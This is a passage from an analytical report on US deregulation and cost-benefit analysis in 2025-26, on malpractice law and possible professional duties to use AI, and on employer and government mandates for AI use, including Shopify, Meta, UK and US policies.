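The most complete removal was in Oregon, where one agency controlled the tool, its staff had another method ready, and no investor or outside company needed the scores. Growth scores lost much of their influence under similar conditions and union pressure, although many states kept the requirement. Ratings and mortgage lenders' credit scores were hardest to give up because outsiders used them as a common scale. Few outsiders depended on the SAT, but it returned, apparently because selective universities found grades and recommendations a poor substitute.

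Organised opposition seems to have mattered less consistently. Unions helped to weaken growth scores, but Oregon dropped its algorithm without a comparable campaign. In California the strongest opponents had a financial interest in the older system, so their victory is weak evidence of how the public would treat a tool that threatened no one's business.

These few well-documented cases cannot show which condition caused a removal to last. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, and the table has only five rows. An agency that quietly drops a tool may attract no attention, so successful removals could be much more common than the table suggests. The tools also differ in quality. Dartmouth may have brought back the SAT simply because it predicted grades better than anything else in an application, regardless of who had imposed the requirement or how many people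 opposed it.

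## The US government waives cost-benefit analysis without repealing it, 2025 and 2026

President Trump's second administration has weakened cost-benefit analysis without repealing the requirement for it. Executive Order 12866, President Clinton's 1993 order requiring that a regulation's benefits justify its costs, is still in force. But since January 2025 a series of orders and memoranda has changed what agencies have to show, especially when they repeal a rule. By contrast, Congress removed credit ratings from federal rules by statute, and universities announced when they stopped requiring the SAT.

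The cost-benefit requirement had lasted more than forty years under presidents of both parties, and courts had also pressed agencies to do the analysis. If required analysis is hard to reverse, this requirement should have been among the hardest to reverse.

### Ten repeals for each new rule

The White House's Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal. For the 2025 fiscal year, the total cost of new rules, minus the savings from repeals, had to be significantly below zero. From 2026, the budget office gives each agency a yearly limit on the costs it may add.

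These targets leave out benefits. Suppose a safety rule costs companies $100 million a year and prevents injuries worth $300 million. Under Order 12866, an analysis of repealing the rule would show a net loss of $200 million a year. Under Order 14192, the repeal counts as a saving of $100 million, which the agency can use to offset the cost of a new rule.

Clark (2025), acting head of OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, wrote in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* that agencies must still weigh benefits against costs, including when they repeal rules. Agencies must do a separate calculation for the cost targets. In that calculation, an agency that repeals a safety rule should not subtract the extra medical bills from its savings if analysts have traditionally classed avoided medical bills as a benefit. The regulation specialists Fraas, Lutter and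 Viscusi (2026) argue in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that for new rules the targets effectively replace the cost-benefit test. A rule with large net benefits can now stall because the agency has not found enough savings elsewhere, although there are exceptions for emergencies and legal deadlines.

The scheme tracks costs fairly carefully. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* gives the example of a rule that costs $200 million every year and a one-year delay that saves $200 million once. At a discount rate of 7%, the delay is worth only $14 million a year, so an agency can't use it to cancel out the permanent cost.

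OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory ones in the 2025 financial year, with savings of $211.8 billion, of which the Treasury accounts for $128.6 billion. The 129-to-1 ratio is inflated because OIRA counted every action that cut costs but only "significant" actions that added them. Of the 646 deregulatory actions, 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations. The agency table has a column for costs and none for benefits, so readers can't tell how many of the repeals would have passed a cost-benefit test.

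### A change to the manual

Order 14192 also withdrew the 2023 version of Circular A-4, the budget office's manual for cost-benefit analysis, and restored the 2003 version. Under the older manual, analysts use discount rates of 3% and 7%. The draft of the 2023 revision proposed 1.7%. A lower rate favours projects and rules whose benefits arrive late, such as dams and limits on greenhouse gases.

The draft also encouraged agencies to consider giving more weight to gains and losses for poorer people. A rule that costs rich households $100 million and brings poor households $80 million in benefits fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. If analysts count each dollar of benefit to the poor households as $1.50, the benefits rise to $120 million and the rule passes.

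Cordes (2026), one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, agreed in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the 2003 manual needed updating, but thought the 1.7% discount rate was too exact and possibly too low. He also wanted agencies to report who gains and loses separately, because a weighted total mixes a rule's efficiency with its fairness. Fraas and colleagues complain that the Biden administration changed the manual to support its social justice initiatives. Both administrations could therefore change which rules pass the test without changing Order 12866.

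### Repealing rules as unlawful

The White House's *Ensuring Lawful Governance* (2025), or Executive Order 14219, gave agencies sixty days to list existing rules in seven classes. The classes include unconstitutional rules, rules that depart from the best reading of a statute, and rules whose public benefits do not outweigh the significant costs they impose on private parties.

In April 2025 the president, in *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, told agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" rules, meaning those whose illegality is apparent from the legal texts, without first asking the public for comments. Federal law allows this for "good cause", for instance if comments would be unnecessary. An agency that had listed a rule but did not plan to repeal it had to send OIRA a one-page explanation, so the burden of justification fell on officials who wanted to keep the rule.

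In May, *Guidance Implementing the President's Memorandum Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (Clark, 2025) explained how agencies should apply *Michigan v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court faulted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for ignoring cost. Agencies were to consider repealing rules that had never had a cost-benefit analysis, unless the statute ruled out considering cost. The lack of an analysis could thus count against an existing rule, even though the agency might repeal that rule without an analysis.

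OIRA went further in memorandum M-25-36 of 21 October 2025. It shortened its 90-day review, normally to 28 days for repeals that rest on a factual record and 14 days for repeals of facially unlawful rules. The memorandum also lets agencies presume that repeals need no separate analysis or consultation under several older orders, such as those protecting states, tribes and property owners.

When agencies repeal facially unlawful rules, OIRA urges them to prepare a "robust" cost-benefit analysis as extra protection in court, but lets them decide whether this is worth the delay. For other repeals, it still expects them to quantify costs and benefits where possible. The costs of a rule on pesticide disposal can be calculated and compared with the harm it avoids, whereas a rule about the American flag on wine labels may need only a qualitative discussion. Agencies may also count greater private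 freedom as a benefit of repeal, even without a dollar value, which could favor repeal even when a rule's measured benefits exceed its costs.

The administration has a reasonable case for faster review. If a rule does $365 million more harm than good each year, cutting the review of its repeal from 90 days to 28 saves $62 million. But if the agency is wrong and the rule does $365 million more good than harm each year, repealing it loses that amount every year until someone restores the rule. Faster review is worth most when officials already have good evidence about the rule's effects.

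### The EPA stops valuing cleaner air

In January 2026 the EPA issued limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of smog-forming pollutants, from new gas turbines. The turbines generate electricity at power plants and, increasingly, for data centres. For about thirty years the agency had estimated the health benefits of such rules in dollars. This time it described possible health effects only in words, according to Fraas and colleagues.

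The EPA said it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of air rules because the estimates were uncertain. To value cleaner air, analysts estimate how a cut in emissions changes the air people breathe, how many early deaths this prevents, and what preventing a death is worth. The agency cited doubts about all three steps. It also said that its past methods had often given the public "false precision and confidence", as quoted in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). It plans to review those methods and seek peer review before estimating such benefits again.

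Errors in the three steps do multiply. If the estimate at each step could be twice or half the true figure, a final estimate of $400 million in benefits could mean a true value anywhere from $50 million to $3.2 billion. Even the low end exceeds the cost of a $40 million rule, but the range doesn't show whether a $200 million rule is worth its cost. Publishing the range would let readers see whether the benefits clearly exceed the cost, and would avoid the false precision the EPA wanted to end.

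Environmental groups replied that the EPA had applied its doubts only to the benefits of regulation. According to NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life*, the agency counted what pollution controls would cost industry but not the early deaths, hospital visits and asthma attacks they would prevent. Fraas and colleagues add that the EPA's science advisers had supported its earlier way of handling uncertainty. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EDF, Allies Sue Trump EPA over Weakened Limits on Smog-Forming Pollution* reports that the agency will no longer value these benefits in any Clean Air Act rule.

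The missing health estimate matters because the final limits are much weaker than a 2024 draft. The EPA had projected that the draft would cut emissions by almost 2,700 tons in 2032, according to E&E News' *Greens take EPA to court over new gas plant standards*. Companies can find out how much they save under the weaker limits, but the EPA did not estimate the harm to health.

### Outsiders publish the missing estimates

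Other organisations can still do the calculation. The EPA repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026 and for power plants in September. That November, Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, published *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, which used the institute's own models of the car market and the electricity system to estimate how the repeals would affect air quality. Cars and power plants that emit more carbon usually emit more of other pollutants too.

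The researchers estimated that the two repeals would eliminate about $780 billion in health benefits from cleaner air. The repeals and a further weakening of vehicle standards that the EPA has announced would together cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050, or about 5,000 a year. For power plants alone, the lost health benefits were more than double the EPA's estimate of the savings. With climate damage included, the losses from the two repeals were more than five times the savings, exceeding them by over $3.4 trillion.

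The EPA, by contrast, puts the savings from the February repeal at more than $1.3 trillion, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Health, environmental groups sue EPA over Trump administration change to climate rules* (2026). The institute's figures omit the turbine rule and depend on the kind of modelling the EPA now considers too uncertain. They also depend on forecasts of electricity demand, which data centres have made harder to predict. Still, they give critics and defenders of the repeals specific assumptions to dispute. They came too late to inform either decision, and no agency had to answer them before it acted.

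### What the courts have decided so far

The administration has also tried to have a court remove a rule instead of repealing it. In 2025 the EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the agency's own 2024 limit on soot, or fine particles, arguing among other things that its previous leaders had failed to consider the cost to businesses. A unanimous panel refused on 26 June 2026, according to *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (Daly, 2026). The judges also rejected arguments from industry groups and Republican-led states that the agency had lacked the power to issue the limit, according to *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* (King, 2026). Within about a year of making its argument about costs, the EPA also issued a new rule that put no value on health benefits.

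Environmental groups and the oil and gas industry have both challenged the turbine rule in the same court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). The court's 2005 ruling that the SEC could at least have given a range would help the environmental groups, but that case involved different statutes. Other groups are challenging the February repeal. Martire's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) listed that case as ongoing in March. Neither lawsuit had a reported ruling on the merits by early December.

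### Is this the end of the requirement?

The administration argues that an agency cannot choose to keep an unlawful rule. If a statute does not permit the rule, no estimate of its benefits can justify keeping it, and asking for comments only prolongs the illegality. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in its 1981 cotton dust ruling. The argument is sound when the illegality is clear, for instance because a court has already ruled on the same point.

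But OIRA tells agencies not to wait for such rulings, and to repeal a rule if they are convinced that it is unlawful and their position has "a reasonably good chance of success". If that means a 60% chance, then 40 of every 100 rules repealed this way would be lawful. Agencies could have kept those 40, and a cost-benefit analysis could have shown whether they should. Some legal scholars and regulatory experts also seriously question whether agencies may skip public comment in this way, according to The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025).

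Stuart Shapiro, the former OIRA analyst, writes in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the norm Reagan and Clinton established may be ending. He accepts that earlier presidents usually got their way when an analysis contradicted them, but says they at least tried to appear to respect the method. Agencies now have formal permission to ignore it in some cases. He thinks a future president who favours strict regulation will have little reason to bring the method back, and that it can survive only outside the executive branch.

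Fraas, a visiting fellow at Resources for the Future, and his colleagues hope the White House will restore the old process. In the meantime, they want Congress to have one of its own agencies, such as the Congressional Budget Office, estimate the effects of major rules and repeals. Congress could also pay independent researchers to make the estimates. Either arrangement would remove the conflict of interest that arises when an administration evaluates its own priorities. They concede that the estimates would inform the public without obliging any agency to act on them.

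The demands on agencies now vary with the kind of decision.

| Decision | Comparison of costs and benefits | Other changes since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New rule | Still required | Ten repeals and enough savings to offset its cost |
| Repeal based on facts | Still required | Review normally within 28 days |
| Repeal of a "facially unlawful" rule | Encouraged | Review normally within 14 days, often no public comment |
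| EPA rule on air pollution | Costs in dollars, health benefits in words | Review of the EPA's past methods |

The requirement therefore still binds agencies that want to regulate, and more strictly than before. It also covers more agencies, because the SEC and other independent agencies now have to submit their significant rules to OIRA. Americans for Prosperity, which supports the policy, welcomes this extension in *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*. For some repeals, however, agencies used to have to produce a written analysis, and analysis is now only encouraged.

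The White House could loosen its own requirement easily because OIRA both enforces Order 12866 and works for the president, and nobody can sue an agency just for breaching the order. The White House has less control over courts, and in M-25-36 OIRA cites *Michigan v. EPA* when it warns agencies not to describe effects only in words when they could quantify them. An agency that skips the analysis saves time at first, but a court may later strike down the repeal.

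A later president could also reverse the changes quickly. Trump's first administration had a milder version of the cost targets, which required agencies to repeal two rules for each new one, and President Biden revoked it on his first day in office. Shapiro doubts that a later president would have a motive to restore full analysis, but one possible motive is that the figures from Resources for the Future would help to justify stricter limits.

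## Malpractice law and professional duties start to ask why AI was not used, 2019 to 2026

Unlike the White House's cost-benefit test, a requirement that grows out of negligence law is not controlled by any single body. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and malpractice is negligence by a professional. When a patient sues, the court compares what the doctor did with what a reasonably competent doctor would have done. If competent doctors normally use a certain tool, or a court decides that they should, a doctor who worked without it has to explain why, even if no legislature required it.

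### Tugs without radios

The best-known American case on this point is about coal barges. In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were towing barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage in fair weather. A gale blew up the next day, and two of the barges sank off New Jersey. Captains of other tows had received a forecast by radio and taken shelter. The crews of the two tugs had their own radios, but these did not work, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

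In the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugs liable for lacking suitable radios, even though their owner had followed the usual practice and only one company on their coast equipped its tugs with them. The opinion, which Whitney abridged in *The T.J. Hooper* for an economics course, accepts that common practice is usually prudent. But Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it would have given the crews the weather forecast.

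In a 1947 case Hand put the reasoning into a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose a radio costs $100 a year and lowers the yearly chance of losing a $50,000 cargo by one percentage point. It is then worth $500 a year, and an owner who does without it is negligent.

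Courts were slower to second-guess doctors, who could usually defend themselves by showing that they had followed medical custom. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) describe how this protection weakened. In 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be evidence of negligence. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington ruled that eye doctors should have given a patient under 40 a cheap test for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people that young. No other court followed that ruling directly. By 2009, however, almost half the states judged doctors by what was reasonable instead of by what most doctors did.

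The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, moved the same way in May 2024, when it approved a new restatement of malpractice law. Restatements do not bind courts, but judges often rely on them. This one defines the standard as reasonable medical care. Customary practice still counts as evidence of such care, but a jury may find a custom inadequate. In a state that adopts this approach, a patient could argue that a doctor should have used a proven AI system before most of her colleagues did. It could also help a doctor who drops an outdated tool that her colleagues still use.

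### Fetal monitoring

Obstetrics shows why a doctor might need that second kind of help. In continuous electronic fetal monitoring, a machine records the baby's heart rate throughout labour, whereas a midwife or nurse would listen at set intervals. Early studies suggested that the machines would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy, according to Froomkin and colleagues. Hospitals made continuous monitoring standard before large trials had tested it.

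*Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* (Ostrem‐Niemcewicz, Holm and Low, 2026), a bulletin for American nurse-midwives, summarises 13 randomised trials with more than 37,000 women. The table gives the risk of each outcome with continuous monitoring, relative to listening to the fetal heart at intervals.

| Outcome | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
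| Caesarean birth | 1.63 | 1.29–2.07 |
| Vaginal birth with instruments | 1.15 | 1.01–1.33 |
| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 | 0.31–0.80 |
| Death of the baby around birth | 0.86 | 0.59–1.23 |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 | 0.84–3.63 |

If 100 in every 1,000 women had a caesarean when staff listened to the baby's heartbeat at intervals, about 163 would have one with continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring halved seizures, but a follow-up of the children who had had seizures found the same number with cerebral palsy in each group at age four. The trials found no clear difference in deaths, but the confidence interval is too wide to rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

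Even so, American hospitals continuously monitor at least 85% of women in labour. For *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice* (2025), De Vries, Low and colleagues spent 121 hours observing one large teaching hospital to find out why. The hospital's policy supported listening for low-risk women, but most of them received continuous monitoring.

Fear of lawsuits was part of the reason. De Vries and colleagues had earlier studied malpractice cases and found that courts mostly side with common practice when medical evidence conflicts with it. Doctors who cited their professional association's evidence-based advice in their defense often lost. An obstetrician who switches off the monitor therefore takes a legal risk, even if the trials support her.

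The monitor may not protect her much either. *Intermittent Auscultation in Labor*, a 2015 review, calls the recordings the main cause of claims over this type of brain injury, although American doctors keep using them partly as a legal defence. Experts for both sides can interpret a recording. One obstetrician told De Vries and colleagues about a study in which experts approved of a doctor's response to a recording, then criticised the same response six months later, after the researchers had changed the outcome to a bad one.

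Other reasons had little to do with the law. Staff could watch several patients' readings from one room, and the recordings made handovers and record-keeping easier. Trainee doctors learned almost nothing about the alternative, and one medical student had spent five weeks on the unit without hearing of it. Some obstetricians also defended monitoring on its merits. One argued that a mother can recover from an unwanted caesarean but never from the death of her baby, so even a rare benefit could justify many operations.

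These habits were hard to change, but change was possible. The hospital's electronic records had ordered continuous monitoring for every new patient by default. A committee of doctors, midwives and nurses made listening the default instead and required anyone who ordered continuous monitoring to select a risk factor. More of the suitable patients then had their babies monitored by listening. People who used the machine again had to justify it, and the committee had made this change without waiting for malpractice law to change.

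In a trial with 47,062 women, computer interpretation of fetal monitor recordings did not improve outcomes for mothers or babies. Malpractice law also hastened the spread of X-rays, which were worth adopting. The warning from fetal monitoring is therefore about tools that become standard before anyone has tested them properly.

### From a better diagnosis to a worse one

Froomkin and colleagues assume that an AI system will one day be measurably better than doctors at some diagnostic task, such as reading scans, and will deserve to become standard. They worry about how malpractice law would then respond.

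1. Courts treat the system as part of reasonable care, so a hospital that misses a tumour without it will probably lose in court. Hospitals and insurers insist on its use.
2. Doctors stop overriding the system, because an override that turns out badly invites a lawsuit. Hospitals save money by employing fewer specialists.
3. Students avoid a specialty with few jobs, and the remaining doctors make fewer diagnoses of their own.
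4. New training data come mostly from cases that the system itself diagnosed. If it repeatedly makes the same mistake, its records contain no better answer to learn from.

For example, a radiologist who can find tumours on images from an old scanner can probably find them on sharper images from a new one. An AI system, however, needs a new set of images on which experts have marked the tumours, and by the time the new scanner arrives, the experts who could mark them may have retired without successors.

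The assumption that AI can outperform doctors already holds for some tasks. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites studies in which AI outperformed experts at reading mammograms and at finding ovarian cancer on ultrasound. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, groups of AI models beat 85% of doctors. Groups that combined people and AI did best, because people and AI made different mistakes. Froomkin and colleagues accept that ordinary malpractice law should require both as long as the combination is better. They fear what happens when the doctor no longer adds anything.

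The later steps are less certain. Developers could train systems on patients' outcomes instead of doctors' opinions, which would reduce the need for human readers. Froomkin and colleagues reply that this takes a lot of work and some outcomes take years to appear. Their argument also depends on doctors losing skills they no longer practise, an effect researchers have since begun to measure.

Froomkin and colleagues consider several remedies. A law could declare that working without AI is never malpractice, but patients would then lose the benefit of better diagnoses. A narrower law could protect doctors who override AI unless they are grossly negligent, but this might encourage too many overrides. A tax on medical AI could pay for a reserve of expert radiologists, though nobody knows how large it should be. Their preferred remedy is to set the legal standard as AI plus meaningful review by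 a doctor. Both would then be compulsory, so hospitals could not save money by removing the doctor.

As AI improves, this remedy costs more per corrected error. Suppose doctors review 10,000 scans a year at $30 each, or $300,000. If the system gets 1,000 scans wrong and the doctors catch half the errors, each correction costs $600. If it gets only 100 wrong and they still catch half, each correction costs $6,000, and the doctors produce 50 useful training examples instead of 500. They will also sometimes override a correct diagnosis. Froomkin and colleagues concede that their solution is expensive and may not last, but they see no better one.

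### Berz's conditions for a duty

Berz, writing mainly about English law, disputes the first step, arguing that statistical superiority is not enough to create a duty to use AI. Under English law, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the doctor's actions and that opinion is logically defensible. In a 1999 case, for instance, a court applied the second condition and found it indefensible not to refer a patient for further examination when there was a small chance of serious harm.

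An average error rate can also hide which patients bear the errors. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, 900 from the majority population and 100 from a minority that was rare in an AI system's training data. Doctors miss the disease in 10% of each group, while the AI misses it in 5% of the majority and 20% of the minority. The AI would miss 65 cases in total and the doctors 100, but missed cases in the minority would double from 10 to 20. If nobody has told a doctor the 20% figure, Hand's formula does not help her with a patient from that minority, because she does not know P. A system that is more accurate than the average doctor may also be no more accurate than the particular doctor using it.

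Berz therefore sets three conditions for a duty to use an AI system. Regulators must have approved it. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, must have endorsed it. And doctors must have enough information about its purpose, training data and limits to judge whether it suits their patients.

Once a tool meets these conditions, Berz expects doctors to use it or explain why they did not. A doctor could explain that the tool was unavailable, that the patient refused it, or that the case was outside its intended use, but unease or a few bad experiences would not be enough. English courts already expect doctors to explain departures from established protocols, so this would not require a new statute. Doctors would have a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if they could also understand, in clinical terms,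 why the system made it.

Berz's position is therefore closer to that of Froomkin and colleagues than it first appears. Both expect the burden of justification to shift to doctors who decline AI, but Berz wants an institution to examine the tool first. Such a check might have slowed the spread of fetal monitoring. However, patients go without a better diagnosis while the institution deliberates.

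The demand for an understandable reason is more questionable. Berz points out that doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the trial details, because they can rely on clear standards of safety and effectiveness. If AI systems had to pass equally demanding trials, a doctor might have better grounds to trust an opaque system that had passed than one that highlights part of a scan to explain its result but has never been through a trial. Berz herself notes that such explanations can overwhelm doctors instead of helping them.

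### What mock jurors think

American malpractice cases often go to juries, and jurors may blame a doctor for ignoring AI regardless of what scholars think the doctor's duty is. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), each participant was randomly assigned one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, what it had found, and whether participants learned its error rate.

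The table shows the results for the brain bleed. The exact figures come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page by AZmed, which sells AI radiology software. They match the university's rounded figures.

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI also missed it, with the share of its all-clears that are wrong | About 33% |
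| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% |

In the brain case, the radiologist was almost 23 percentage points more likely to lose when AI had found what she missed than when both had missed it. In the chest case the difference was about 15 points (78.7% against 63.5%). In the blame model from the opening section, this would increase the blame for overriding a tool that turns out to be right. Telling participants that half of the AI's alarms were false removed the whole penalty in the brain case, so a radiologist's lawyer would want the jury to hear the error rate.

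The experiment tested how people judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI, not one who fails to use it. Participants who read the version without AI were not told that a system had been available. The results give a cautious radiologist a reason to avoid AI, since 56% of participants blamed her when she missed a bleed without it and 73% blamed her when she overrode a correct alarm. But a radiologist with a good system should miss fewer bleeds and so face fewer lawsuits. The participants also judged a short written case alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate.

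An earlier experiment on treatment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), gave 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Doctors who accepted advice to give standard care reduced their risk of liability, but those who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care were not similarly protected. The participants were more tolerant of AI than some scholars had predicted, since those scholars expected doctors to get into trouble for following unusual advice.

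In some countries, the outcome of such cases depends on court-appointed experts rather than lay jurors, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Experts may know more than jurors about a system's error rate, but they may also be more attached to their profession's customs.

Hospitals can reduce the penalty by changing how radiologists work. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment with 282 participants in which the radiologist again missed a brain bleed. According to AJMC (2026), AI had flagged the bleed, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made it worse. Participants sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once. But a second reading takes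 time, so fear of liability could add work even when that reading does not improve the diagnosis.

### Duties in force and duties predicted

Doctors, lawyers and company directors already have general duties of care that can cover AI, but a specific duty to use it is still mostly a prediction.

| Profession | Duty in force | Possible future duty |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Take reasonable care and be ready to explain departures from recognised guidance | Use AI that is better than doctors or that a body such as NICE has endorsed |
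| Lawyers | Understand the AI tools they use and check the results | Use AI for some tasks |
| Company directors | Inform themselves adequately before a decision | Consult AI before some decisions |

Berz states that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations, and cites no judgment that found a doctor negligent for working without AI. Berz's example of endorsement is NICE guidance on software that helps doctors read the brain scans of stroke patients. Such guidance could become evidence against a doctor who ignores it, but it is not a general order to use AI. The National Health Service lists 29 compliance steps for adopting an AI system, 20 of them required by law, so a hospital without such a system may have a good excuse for now.

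In Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, the American Bar Association advised that lawyers who use generative AI need a reasonable understanding of what it can and cannot do, must protect clients' secrets and must check its output as far as the task requires. They may bill only for the hours they actually work, even if AI has made the job much faster. The association did not require lawyers to use AI, but said it is conceivable that they will eventually have to use it to do some tasks competently. Its opinions are advisory, and each state sets and enforces its own rules.

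In the 2018 Ontario case *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.*, a dispute after a fall, the losing side objected to the legal costs the winner wanted it to pay. The judge reduced them and remarked that the winner's lawyers would have needed much less preparation time if they had used AI. Nobody had accused the lawyers of negligence, and the remark created no duty to use AI. But if other judges reasoned the same way, clients who won would recover less money for research done by hand and would have reason to ask their lawyers why they had not used AI.

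Company directors have more freedom. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally do not second-guess a decision made in good faith and with adequate information, even if it loses money. Katja Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, has examined how this rule applies to boards that use AI. The requirement of adequate information could eventually include a duty to consult AI. If a cheap and well-tested system could have warned a board that a takeover target was overvalued, shareholders might argue that directors who never consulted it were poorly informed. The directors could answer that they had taken advice from bankers and accountants, a defense courts have long accepted. That defense will weaken if bankers and accountants start to rely on such systems themselves.

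## Governments and employers begin to expect AI use, 2025 and 2026

Courts have not yet required doctors or company directors to use AI, but some employers already require their staff to. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, sent employees a memo in late March 2025, according to Fortune (2025). It required teams to "demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI" before asking for more staff or resources.

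Suppose a support team of ten has enough work for twelve people. To hire two more, its manager once had to show only that the extra work existed, but now she must also show that AI can't do it. If AI could handle a sixth of the team's requests, her case fails. She can hardly know whether it could without trying the tools, so the rule makes her use AI even if she ends up hiring.

Lütke's main reason was that people learn to use AI well only by using it a lot, and that many give up after one poor answer. He had earlier invited staff to experiment, but wrote that this had been "too much of a suggestion". The memo also added questions about AI use to performance reviews and applied to everyone, including executives.

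Other technology companies followed. In November 2025 Meta's head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff that the company would reward "exceptional AI-driven impact", according to HR Grapevine (2025). This impact became a "core expectation" in reviews from 2026. Built In reports that Microsoft asks staff to quantify their use of AI in reviews, and that the head of its developer division called using AI "no longer optional". Promotions at the consulting firm Accenture now depend partly on using AI, according to Fortune (2026). Even managers in the Amazon group that includes Ring doorbells had to show how AI helped them do "more with less" without adding staff.

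Meta's wording at least refers to results. Where reviews instead measure how much people use AI, someone who does excellent work without it can score badly, and her colleagues have a reason to use AI on tasks where it doesn't help.

Most of these rules require people to use a tool in their work, not to include an AI analysis in each decision. Shopify's rule comes closest to a legitimacy requirement in the sense used here, because managers can reject a staffing request that doesn't address AI.

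### What two governments ask of their officials

The British government set out a similar principle in March 2025 but attached no penalty. According to the UK Government's *Prime Minister* (2025), a press release issued the day before a speech by Keir Starmer, nobody should spend "substantive time" on a task that digital tools or AI can do "better, quicker and to the same high quality and standard".

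Those conditions are demanding. An official might take 30 minutes to write a letter. If AI drafts it in one minute but she needs 35 to check and correct it, the principle gives her no reason to use AI. If checking takes ten minutes and the letter is at least as good, she should use AI under the principle. The press release doesn't explain who makes this comparison, or what happens to an official who carries on without AI.

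The government has backed the principle with training and some early results. In a test with the charity Citizens Advice, an AI helper halved the time call handlers took to answer complex questions. The Government Digital Service lists an AI training programme for all civil servants that began in October 2025. Starmer said in Civil Service World's *PM acknowledges ‘risks’ with increased use of AI in government* that he was pushing the change from the centre. He suggested that AI could collect information for planning and probation officers, who would still make the decisions and have more time for professional judgement.

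The American policy has more written requirements, most of which apply to agencies as a whole. In April 2025, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum numbered M-25-21. He told agencies that they "must lean forward" on adopting effective AI and remove unnecessary requirements that stand in its way (Vought, 2025). Every agency had to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days, and the larger ones had to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI within 180 days.

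An agency that doesn't use AI covered by the memorandum, and doesn't expect to, must say so in a published written statement, but it doesn't have to give reasons. Individual staff are only "encouraged" to use AI, and the memorandum does not require them to justify working without it.

| Policy | What it asks | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| UK principle, March 2025 | Officials should leave tasks to AI that it does better and faster | Expected |
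| US memorandum, April 2025: agencies | Appoint an AI chief and promote adoption | Required in writing |
| US memorandum, April 2025: individual staff | Use AI where it helps | Between permitted and expected |
| Shopify, 2025 | Show that AI can't do the work before asking for more staff | Required in writing |
| Meta, from 2026 | Show "AI-driven impact" in performance reviews | Required in writing |

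Both governments' policies still let an official decide a case without using AI or explaining why she didn't. But her workload may pressure her to use it, as the writing of federal regulations illustrates.

### Twenty minutes for a draft

To make a rule, an American agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final version with a detailed justification. The final document is often hundreds of pages long, and the process can take years. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to speed this up by having Google's Gemini AI model write the drafts.

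The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a rule should take 30 days to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review. He said that getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. At a December 2025 demonstration for more than 100 employees, the presenter estimated that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. According to meeting notes, Zerzan said "We want good enough" and did not expect rules to be perfect or even very good.

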